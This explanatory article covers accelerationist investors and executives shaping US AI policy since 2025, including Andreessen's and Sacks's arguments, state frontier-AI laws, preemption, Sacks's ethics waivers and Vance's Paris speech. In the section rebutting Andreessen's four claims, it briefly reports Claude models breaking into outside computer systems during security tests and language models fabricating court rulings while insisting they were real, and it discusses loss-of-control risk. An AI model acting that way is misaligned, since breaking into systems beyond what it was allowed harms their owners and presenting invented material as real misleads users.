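# Accelerationist investors and executives in US federal AI policy since 2025

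## What accelerationists say about catastrophic risk, and how federal AI policy is made

Since December 2024, venture investors and technology executives have gained substantial influence over US policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Some have held White House posts, and others have advised President Donald Trump or funded election campaigns. Many are accelerationists, people who believe that companies should develop AI as fast as possible and that slowing it does more harm than good. Most want few federal rules for AI developers and want the federal government to override the AI laws that states have begun to pass.

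Accelerationists are impatient with talk of existential risk, which here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. They tend to call everyone who takes that risk seriously a "doomer", including some who build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time).

The best-known statement of the accelerationist view is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which Marc Andreessen published in October 2023. Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he wrote, as quoted by 404 Media, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He also listed "existential risk" among enemy ideas. According to the encyclopedia entry *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, commentators consider the essay a manifesto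 for "effective accelerationism", a movement that wants technology to advance without restraint.

The argument that delaying AI leads to deaths is decisive only if the chance of catastrophe is close to zero. Someone who put that chance at even a few percent would have to weigh the people whom slower progress would fail to save against the people whom a disaster would kill, and either number could be larger. The argument therefore depends heavily on the reasons for setting the risk aside, and Andreessen and his allies repeatedly give four in their writing.

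### The four claims

Andreessen (2023) argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* that AI is a tool with no aims of its own, and called the idea that it will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argued that animals fight to survive because evolution shaped them to, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also thought the fear unscientific, and asked what the testable hypothesis was and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He did accept one danger, that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. But every bad use he could think of was already a crime, and he expected defenders to have AI as well.

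The worry about losing control of AI does not depend on AI being alive or wanting things the way an animal does. A program with an objective searches for steps that achieve it, and some of the steps that work may be ones its makers never intended and would have forbidden. Researchers can test for this, which partly meets Andreessen's demand for a hypothesis. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real outside computer systems during security tests while pursuing their assigned tasks. These break-ins were far from causing extinction, but they are hard to reconcile with the assurance that people control the software.

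The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he still found Andreessen's argument weak. He noted that Andreessen promises "infinitely compassionate" AI tutors but insists that AI is only code when discussing its dangers. Jacobs also pointed out that language models had already done things their makers neither expected nor planned, such as generating fake court decisions along with assurances that they were real.

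**Progress is gradual, and competition keeps any one system from dominating.** David Sacks, a technology investor and podcast host, became the White House special adviser for AI and crypto in 2025, informally the "AI czar". On 9 August 2025 he wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". He was disputing the prediction of a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model uses its intelligence to improve itself, leaves its rivals behind and soon becomes a godlike superintelligence. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) covered the post the next day, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints it in full.

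Sacks saw the opposite. He said the leading models scored similarly on benchmarks, the standard tests of ability, and companies kept overtaking one another, which he thought should be impossible if one had taken off. Models were also becoming more specialised, some stronger in coding and others in mathematics. Five American companies were competing at the frontier, and open-source models, which customers can run and adapt themselves, offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. He added that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives and that people had to prompt them heavily and check their output.

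He qualified his opening line, saying that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change" and that the market might yet shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ended. The caveat is fair, but it complicates policy, because one summer's benchmark rankings can't justify a rule meant to last for years.

The larger difficulty is that the post addresses only the worry that one system will dominate the rest, which is less likely if five companies are evenly matched. Any of the five models could still help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control, and a company with four close rivals has less room to hold a model back. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how large the risk of catastrophic harm was. They also could not commit to automatically blocking a model's release if it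 had not passed independent safety tests, according to a Chinese-language news report by 張 (2026), *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*. Competition may not be the reason for their reluctance, but it had not led them to make that commitment.

**Sacks sees government control of information as the real danger.** In the same post, he wrote that the most likely dystopia was "a marriage of corporate and state power". His example was the Twitter Files, internal documents from the social media company now called X, which he believed showed the government using the company's content moderation to censor. He argued that having several strong private companies makes that harder to repeat, while a market with one winner is "more likely to produce Orwellian outcomes".

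Andreessen had made a similar case two years earlier. He wrote that once a framework exists for restricting even the worst content, agencies and pressure groups will always ask for more restrictions. He expected AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", so the fight over what AI may say would matter far more than the fight over social media. He thought stopping AI from spreading at all would take a world government watching every computer.

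A person can share Sacks's fear and also fear losing control of AI. But his fear doesn't fit the safety laws that California and New York passed in 2025 very well. Those laws deal with mass deaths, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and they require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. They do not prescribe what a model may say about politics or history. His fear fits one detail better: New York exempts the incident reports from its public records law, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes, so a government office will hold safety information that the public can't see.

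There is also some tension in using an argument for dispersed power to move authority over AI from fifty states to one federal government. An accelerationist could reply that a single light federal rule means less government in total. That is true only while the rule stays light, and later presidents and Congresses could make it stricter.

Andreessen argued that fear of AI serves incumbents, borrowing a story that economists tell about Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban out of conviction, while bootleggers profited from it by selling illegal alcohol. In AI, he wrote, the Baptists are people who sincerely expect a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source rivals. This is called regulatory capture, in which an industry or firm shapes regulation for its own benefit.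 He also counted salaried AI safety researchers as bootleggers because they are "paid to be doomers".

Sacks took the suspicion further. Fortune (2025) reported in November that he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors. He tied the donors to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where charity does the most good and has funded much AI safety research. Whether a particular company has used safety fears in this way depends on its conduct, which can't be inferred from a theory of motives. The theory also applies to Andreessen, its author, since he gets paid more the more AI succeeds, as Jacobs remarked in his notes.

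### Differences within the group

Elon Musk is an exception to this pattern. SiliconANGLE (2023) named him among the public figures who had warned of an out-of-control AI destroying humanity, and he has put the chance of a catastrophe well above zero. Yet he founded an AI company, xAI, which has built models as fast as anyone and has challenged Colorado's AI law in court. Someone can believe AI is dangerous and still race to build it, for instance because he expects others to race anyway and trusts himself more than them. A person's business or politics is therefore an unreliable guide to their beliefs about risk.

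On the economy, at least, Fortune (2025) put Sacks close to a middle position between Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, in an article about his August post. His emphasis has also varied. In January 2026 he complained that pessimism could make America lose the AI race (Fortune, 2026), which concerns the consequences of caution and not the size of the risk. Andreessen had already called Chinese dominance of AI the single greatest risk.

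Some of the officials who carry out federal AI policy have said little in public about catastrophic risk, but their silence is poor evidence of what they believe. Andreessen's firm, by contrast, has kept republishing its arguments. Horowitz and Andreessen (2026) reissued their discussion of the Manifesto on New Year's Day. In July, *Replay 2025* (Horowitz, Andreessen and colleagues, 2026) reissued a conversation they had with Sacks about AI policy.

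### The state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes their common core as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework sets out how a developer will assess and limit the dangers of its models. The report calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point", so support for these laws extends beyond people who expect a catastrophe.

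California's law, SB 53, came first and took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier model developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois's law takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amended version of March 2026 closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

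The act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. All developers of these models must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. 張 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the bill for a year, then publicly supported it a month after Hochul signed it.

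The act, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by giving expert help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or by "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". This threshold is far lower than extinction. Someone could agree with everything Andreessen wrote about killer robots and still see a reason for the law, since he accepted that AI will help people who mean harm.

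Colorado's AI law addresses consumer protection rather than catastrophic risk. The original 2024 act placed a duty of reasonable care on companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems, and required annual impact assessments. Colorado dropped both requirements before the act took effect, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The replacement, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

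Companies must disclose and document their use of such tools. People who receive an adverse decision can correct errors in their personal data and, in some cases, ask for a human to reconsider the decision. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The privacy group EPIC points out that many industries are exempt. In late November 2026, the law was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026), though xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

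EPIC also describes the Colorado act as a prime target of the Trump administration. The act has nothing to do with existential risk, so doubts about that risk can't explain the targeting.

### Who can override a state law

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, federal law prevails where it conflicts with state law. Congress can therefore override state AI laws, which is called preemption. It can expressly bar states from regulating a subject, or it can pass rules that leave no room for a conflicting state law. A federal agency can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but only with authority from Congress. A moratorium, here a federal bar on enforcing state AI laws for a fixed number of years, is a form of preemption and needs an act of Congress. Most bills need the votes of sixty of the hundred senators to end debate, so one party can seldom pass such a measure alone. 張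 reports that, as of 4 November 2026, Congress had passed no law setting general rules for private AI systems.

A president acting alone cannot repeal or suspend a state law. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies. It binds them within the powers they already have, and the next president can withdraw it. The Supreme Court applied this limit on presidential power in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), holding that a memorandum from President George W. Bush could not override a Texas court rule, even though Bush was trying to carry out an international court's judgment.

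An order can still put pressure on states. It can direct the Justice Department to sue a state, for example on the ground that its law burdens interstate trade, though a judge decides the case. It can also direct agencies to withhold grant money where the grant's statute gives them that choice. Even a state that expects to win in court may give in to avoid the legal expense or because it needs the grant money.

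Trump signed an order on 11 December 2025 directing a challenge to state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

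## The investors and executives appointed to the White House

David Sacks helped shape the December 2025 order against state AI laws, according to *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR story published by Michigan Public. At the time, he was also a partner in a venture capital firm with stakes in hundreds of companies tied to AI. Trump gave government jobs to several people from venture capital and technology firms, and the five below held posts that involved AI.

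| Appointee | Came from | Post | Formal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Craft Ventures (co-founder and partner) | Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, part-time | Advised the President and shared charge of the AI Action Plan |
| Sriram Krishnan | Andreessen Horowitz (general partner) | Senior policy adviser for AI, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Helped coordinate AI policy across agencies |
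| Michael Kratsios | Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers | Director of the same office | Runs the office and shared charge of the AI Action Plan |
| Scott Kupor | Andreessen Horowitz (managing partner) | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Runs the agency that oversees the federal civil service |
| Emil Michael | Uber (former chief business officer) | Under secretary of defense for research and engineering | Oversees military research and technology |

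Trump announced Sacks's appointment to a new post on 5 December 2024, saying Sacks would "guide policy for the Administration" on AI and cryptocurrency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2024). Sacks, a former chief operating officer of the payments company PayPal, was one of Trump's main fundraisers in Silicon Valley. In June 2024 he co-hosted an event at his San Francisco home where tickets cost $300,000 each.

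Sacks had less formal power than the announcement implied. A White House adviser can draft an order and persuade the President to sign it, but can't issue regulations or sue a state. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump’s Selection of an “AI Czar” Raises Concerns About Conflicts of Interest* quotes Time magazine's view that it was "unclear how much power this role has". The Senate had to confirm Kratsios, Kupor and Michael but had no vote on Sacks.

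Krishnan and Kratsios got their posts later that month (Nextgov's *Trump announces more tech policy team members*, 2024). Krishnan had joined Andreessen Horowitz in 2021 and opened its London office, which invested in AI and crypto, according to the Milken Institute's *Sriram Krishnan*. Trump wanted him to ensure "continued American leadership in AI" and to work closely with Sacks (statement in American Kahani's *Trump Appoints Internet Entrepreneur Sriram Krishnan as Senior Policy Advisor*, 2024). Kratsios had been US chief technology officer in Trump's first term (AFP, 2026). The White House science office went more than two years of that term without a confirmed director, so the Computing Research Association welcomed the early start on filling the post (*President-Elect Trump Names OSTP Director*, 2025).

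Kupor's and Michael's posts have less to do with state AI laws. Kupor's agency handles the federal workforce, Michael's office handles military technology, and neither writes rules for private AI developers.

Marc Andreessen, Krishnan's former boss, took no government post at first. In December 2024 he told the journalist Bari Weiss that he had spent about half his time since the election at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, advising on policy. Elon Musk had a formal role leading the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting project. AI regulation was not its main focus, but a lawyer quoted in *OpenAI’s nightmare* (Goldman, 2024) thought Musk could use it to remove rules that hindered his company xAI.

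### What they had said about catastrophic risk

Sacks sounded less sure of himself before he took office. In posts he reportedly deleted later, he wrote that he favoured faster technological progress but found "something unsettling" about OpenAI's stated mission to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. To the extent that OpenAI might succeed, he wrote, "it's a reason for concern". Goldman points out that Sacks and Musk had a history of criticising OpenAI, and that Craft Ventures had invested in its competitor xAI. That rivalry may have influenced his remark.

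By December 2025, Sacks was "not that worried" that AI would prove catastrophic, he told The Hugh Hewitt Show in the radio interview *David Sacks, President Trump’s Czar On AI* (2025). When Hewitt asked whether advanced civilisations inevitably destroy themselves with their own technology, Sacks replied that he understood the concern but that it was "pretty much in the realm of science fiction". He said a chatbot was like a better web search and could not set its own objective. He also thought people had taken the comparison with nuclear weapons too far, since anyone could use the best AI models on a phone, although he accepted that AI has military uses.

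The two positions are compatible if Sacks fears AGI but thinks today's models are nowhere near it. His confidence would then be a judgement about timing, which new models could overturn. His point about phones is weaker, because a technology that everyone can use is also available to people who want to do harm, a danger Andreessen himself had accepted.

Musk, by contrast, has supported limits on AI development. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He also supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that failed in 2024. Max Tegmark, who wrote the letter, hoped Musk would push Trump towards stronger safety standards.

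Krishnan's and Kratsios's views on existential risk before they took office are harder to establish. Krishnan was a partner at a firm whose co-founder had called the idea a category error, but he may not have shared that view.

### A part-time job with a limit of 130 days

Sacks served as a special government employee, a category Congress created so that agencies could hire outside experts for short periods without making them give up their other work. These employees can work for the government on at most 130 days in any 365. They may keep a private salary and, unlike senior officials, don't have to publish their finances.

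The arrangement suited Sacks, who had said on his podcast, *All-In*, that his firm's legal agreements would probably keep him from taking a full-time job. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, cited reports that the incoming administration had scaled back the role because Sacks did not want to leave Craft or go through Senate confirmation. Sacks wrote on X that he wanted to split his time equally between Washington and Silicon Valley, which would put him in Washington for 130 days a year, based on a five-day week.

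By September 2025, Senator Warren and seven other members of Congress doubted that Sacks was keeping to the limit. They explained in a letter published by Warren's office (2025) that a day counts if the employee is paid for it or does more than trivial work, so an afternoon of White House calls from California would count as a whole day. If Sacks had worked every business day since the inauguration, he would have reached the limit on 25 July. Craft said he split his weeks to stay under it, and the White House said it counted only the days when he worked as czar. The government had not published a tally, so the members asked for a list of dates.

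Sacks left the role in late March 2026, fourteen months after he started. An appointment can legally last that long because the limit applies only to days worked, as Bose explained for Reuters. At an even half-time pace, he would have reached 130 days in January 2026. He may have worked a little less than that, and his earliest days would also have dropped out of the 365-day count by then. Nobody outside the government can check whether he stayed within the limit without the tally of his days.

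### The ethics waivers

Federal criminal law forbids government employees, including temporary ones, from working on matters that affect their own finances. Given Sacks's investments, the ban would ordinarily have kept him out of much of the job. An agency can waive the ban if it decides that the financial interest is too small to affect the employee's integrity, and the White House gave Sacks two such waivers.

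The first, dated 5 March 2025, covered cryptocurrency. *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) reports that Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto investments, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks. He kept shares in BitGo, which stores cryptocurrency for customers, and Lightning Labs, which develops Bitcoin software, worth about 2.5% and 1.1% of his total assets. The White House acknowledged that he could affect the value of his remaining crypto investments but considered them too small a share of his wealth to matter. Warren objected that the public could not check the percentages because his financial disclosure was confidential. Small percentages of a large fortune can also be large sums. NPR describes Sacks as a billionaire, and the combined 3.6% of $1 billion would be $36 million.

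The White House posted David Sacks's AI waiver on 13 June 2025, almost five months after he started work. According to the waiver, he was selling his stakes in the big AI developers and data-centre companies, including xAI and Meta, Axios (2025) reported. He kept much more in AI than he had kept in crypto. The New York Times counted 708 remaining technology investments, 449 of them in companies tied to AI, according to TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest ‘Hit Piece’ a ‘Willful Misunderstanding’*. His public filings don't give the value of those stakes or the dates of the sales he had promised. The count is a poor measure of the money involved, since many software start-ups have some tie to AI, but it is hard to dismiss without the missing values.

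### The conflict-of-interest dispute

The Times published its investigation, "Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends", on 30 November 2025. The newspaper alleged that Sacks had pushed to relax limits on exporting AI chips, which could bring Nvidia and other chipmakers up to $200 billion in new sales. He had also supported the GENIUS Act, a 2025 law on cryptocurrencies pegged to the dollar, while a company in his portfolio stood to gain from it. Public Citizen's *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve* called for his resignation. Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that the documents were "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance".

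Sacks replied that the job had cost him a lot of money because he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments to take it. He called the article a "nothing burger" and complained that the reporters had moved on to a new accusation each time he disproved one. His lawyers, quoted in The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict* (2025), said he had completed every step the Office of Government Ethics thought necessary and denied that he had worked on AI policy for a time without ethics clearance. Before publication, the Times dropped a reference to a dinner between Sacks and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that never took place. The paper said it stood by its reporting.

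Sacks's claim that he followed the procedure is well supported, and the published accounts don't show that he broke the law. His claim that the ethics office found no conflict of interest is harder to accept. A waiver lets someone work despite a financial interest, and according to the crypto waiver, Sacks had such an interest. According to the same document, the White House only had to consult the ethics office and could make the final decision itself.

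The dispute does less to explain why Sacks opposed AI regulation. When President Joe Biden issued an order on AI safety in October 2023, Sacks complained on X that it had ended a "completely free and unregulated market for software development". He held that view long before he entered government, but by then he had also been investing in technology companies for years. Both his beliefs and his investments gave him reason to support the same policy, so nobody can tell from the policy which mattered more.

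Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, cared less about the money. "My bigger problem is his judgment", he told NPR after lobbying at Mar-a-Lago against Sacks's policies. Bannon wanted AI companies to pause their pursuit of superintelligence until people understood the dangers better, and said he had seen nothing from Sacks's side to reduce the risk.

### Departures and a new council in 2026

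On 25 March 2026 Trump named the first thirteen members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), an outside body that makes recommendations to the White House. Sacks and Kratsios co-chair the council. Trump had promised Sacks a leading role on it in December 2024.

*President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (White House, 2026) lists Andreessen, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, and Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle. Michael Dell and Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, are also members. Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard run nuclear energy companies, Fred Ehrsam co-founded the crypto exchange Coinbase, and the investor David Friedberg hosts *All-In* with Sacks. The physicist John Martinis is the only university scientist.

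By contrast, eight of the fifteen members of Trump's first-term PCAST were university scientists and only two were chief executives, according to *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026). The new list left out both Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (Goldman, 2026). It also included no one from Anthropic. The council can have up to twenty-four members, so Trump had room to add people with other views.

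News outlets disagreed about whether Sacks was still the White House AI and crypto czar. He told Bloomberg Television on 26 March that he had been given 130 days and that "we've now used up that time", as quoted in The Hill's *David Sacks says he’s no longer White House AI, crypto czar*. An administration official confirmed his exit to Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. But Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* quoted a senior adviser to Trump who said that Sacks would keep his AI and crypto duties: "David will always be his crypto and AI czar."

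The first account is more convincing, because it comes from Sacks himself and the legal limit explains it. The adviser may have meant that Trump would keep asking for Sacks's advice, and Sacks did say that he would keep promoting the administration's AI policy. The confusion lasted for months. In June, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) treated the job as over, while The Next Web's *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* still called Sacks the czar.

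Krishnan announced in early June that he would leave at the end of the month. He gave no reason, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, but said he wanted to work on the "large challenges facing America" related to AI. He planned to start an AI policy institution and to keep advising the White House from outside.

### How much influence they had

Sacks's influence is the best documented. Trump's order of 23 January 2025, which Counsel Stack reproduces, put the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, Sacks's post, jointly in charge of the Action Plan. The December 2025 order required a new Justice Department task force to consult him when choosing which state laws to challenge. He confirmed to Hewitt that he would meet the task force's lawyers.

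Sources disagree about how much of the December order he wrote. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by a watchdog group, calls him its author, while NPR says only that he helped shape it. NPR also reports that the idea stalled the first few times he proposed it, so his backing was evidently not enough without the President's.

Despite his background, Krishnan does not appear to want to remove every obstacle to AI development. In May 2026 he helped broker an agreement under which Google, Microsoft and xAI would give the government access to new models before release, with thirty days to assess their abilities and security risks.

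Krishnan's former firm lobbied for months for the December order, and The Next Web asked whether his departure would weaken the firm's influence on policy. The firm may well have benefited from having a former partner in the White House. But OpenAI and Google lobbied for the same order, and Krishnan's old job doesn't show that he acted on the firm's behalf. PCAST's membership list also isn't enough to show that its members steer policy, because Trump is free to ignore their recommendations. Tegmark's hopes for Musk went largely unmet in 2025. If Musk did argue for stricter safety standards, he did not stop Trump from turning against the kind of state laws Musk had once supported.

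The campaign against those laws also continued after Sacks's time as czar. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, who had worked with Sacks and Krishnan on overriding state laws, was continuing that work in June, even as other officials gained influence over AI policy.

Sacks defended the December order by telling Hewitt that fifty sets of reporting rules would hamper start-ups and could make America lose the race with China. Neither argument relied on his doubts about catastrophe. Someone who took existential risk seriously could accept both and still want the state safety laws to stand until Congress passed something better. Sacks called California's safety law "burdensome" and did not mention the disasters it was meant to prevent.

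## Vice President Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit, February 2025

On 11 February 2025, three weeks after taking office, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The University of Arizona describes the speech as his first foreign address. In it, he outlined the new administration's AI policy to other governments, months before Congress took up state AI laws.

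The Paris summit was the third in a series. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024, and safety was again the main subject. France named its meeting the AI Action Summit. In their *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the organisers promised "tangible action" and a shift "from science fiction to reality", with a showcase of fifty projects serving the public interest. France also announced more than €109 billion of investment commitments, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The hosts had moved safety down the agenda before Vance arrived, so he was not solely responsible for that change.

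### What Vance argued

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes. Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) gives the full transcript. He said he was there to talk about "AI opportunity". He said conferences on new technology are often "too self-conscious, too risk averse", and that AI called for the opposite attitude. He compared AI with the steam engine and said a new industrial revolution would never happen if overregulation deterred innovators from taking risks.

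Vance's sharpest line about safety came in a passage on electricity. He complained that allied countries were losing their industry and driving reliable power off their grids just when AI needed more of it. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He said it would be won by building power plants and chip factories. When Vance was Trump's running mate, Nicholas Welch profiled him for the newsletter ChinaTalk and found that he already blamed Europe's weakness on deindustrialisation and wanted American innovation to reach beyond software. The need for more power plants is not a reason to skip testing AI models for dangerous abilities, since a country can do both.

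Vance then said that those demanding regulation most aggressively were "very often the people who already have an incumbent advantage". When a large company asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. This is a milder version of Andreessen's argument about bootleggers. GZERO Media reported that Vance had previously gone further, claiming that technology companies talked about existential risk as a lobbying tactic. In Paris he also promised a level playing field for "big tech, little tech and all other developers". Andreessen Horowitz had published a "Little Tech Agenda" the previous summer, but the shared slogan doesn't show that the firm was involved in the speech.

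A law can protect the public and also benefit a large company, so asking who gains from a rule is sensible but doesn't settle whether the rule is good. Vance named no company in Paris and gave no example of a safety rule that an incumbent had used to hold back its rivals.

Vance criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content, for "policing so-called misinformation". He said the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, burdened small firms with endless compliance costs. He did not name the EU's AI Act, which, unlike those two laws, puts safety duties on developers of the most capable models. He also objected on commercial grounds, saying that some foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies and that the United States "cannot and will not accept that".

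As examples of ideological bias, Vance recalled AI image generators that had shown George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He promised that American AI would be free of such bias and would never restrict citizens' free speech. Sacks shares his fear that AI could be used for censorship. But keeping the promise would require someone in government to decide what counts as bias, which would give officials a say in what models produce.

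Vance's last point was about workers. He said that AI "will never replace human beings" and that industry leaders who talked about replacing workers missed the point. He expected AI to make people more productive and raise their wages, and he promised American workers "a seat at the table" in every major policy decision.

### Whether he answered the case for existential risk

Near the end, Vance described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". He argued that holding back on AI would endanger the project that Lafayette and the American founders had begun. He granted that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window", but said that "focus matters" and that the focus now should be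 on opportunity.

Vance did not claim that AI was safe. He said the administration would stop hostile states from acquiring AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people", accepting that some AI systems could do serious harm.

Vance did not mention extinction, loss of control or engineered diseases. A CNN report on the speech, carried by ABC 17 News, did mention the possibility of AI escaping human control. It also cited a study that the State Department commissioned under the previous administration, which warned of "catastrophic" national security risks and called for emergency safeguards.

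Vance's comparison of AI to a sword is the closest the speech comes to an argument about AI's dangers, and it covers only misuse. A sword does nothing until someone picks it up, so its danger depends only on who holds it. The comparison leaves out loss of control, which could happen even with AI in the right hands. Vance may have had a reply to people who fear that, but he didn't give one in Paris.

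Vance therefore ranked safety below growth without giving a reason to think the risk is small. Nor did he weigh the benefits lost to slower progress against the disasters that caution might prevent. But a short address to diplomats is a poor place for technical argument, and most politicians would put a likely economic gain ahead of a danger that experts dispute. He said the focus should be on opportunity "now", which leaves room to change the order later.

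### The declaration and the two refusals

The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing declaration. The text posted by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada lists fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. CSIS counts sixty-one. China, France and India signed, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

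The declaration contains little about catastrophic risk. Its priorities include wider access to AI, environmental sustainability, good working conditions and "avoiding market concentration", the last of which Vance might have welcomed. It calls for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and notes the voluntary commitments that came out of them. The signatories promise to address risks to "information integrity" and continue work on transparency. The declaration does not limit frontier models or require that they be tested.

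Reuters reported that the US did not immediately explain its refusal to sign the summit declaration, and the Law Gazette wrote that it had declined to explain. According to CSIS, American officials reportedly disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also mentions wide speculation that the language on diversity was part of the reason. If that is right, the refusal had more to do with the administration's wider politics than with AI risk. A government that took existential risk very seriously could have refused to sign the same text for being too weak.

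Britain, like the United States, refused to sign the summit declaration. Its spokesman said the government agreed with much of the text but felt it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. Downing Street denied following the American lead, and BusinessCloud quoted the spokesperson as saying, "This isn't about the US." RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests that the refusal could be read as willingness to defend the legacy of the Bletchley summit. That reading is generous, since a wish to stay on good terms with Trump would explain the refusal just as well, but Britain's stated objection was that the text did too little on security.

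### Reactions, and the summits after Paris

American business groups welcomed the speech. Michael Richards (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce called it "a much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market think tank R Street, praised the speech's vision of "permissionless innovation", meaning that people should be able to try new technology without first asking a regulator. The education company DeepLearning.AI welcomed the change of focus in a letter titled *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*. The letter argues that AI isn't inherently unsafe and that people should talk about using it responsibly, which places the danger in the user, as Vance's comparison of AI to a sword did.

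President Emmanuel Macron of France partly agreed with Vance on regulation, although the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a widening international rift over AI. In his closing address, which Vance left too early to hear, Macron favoured cutting red tape but said AI still needed regulation to be trustworthy, according to DW.

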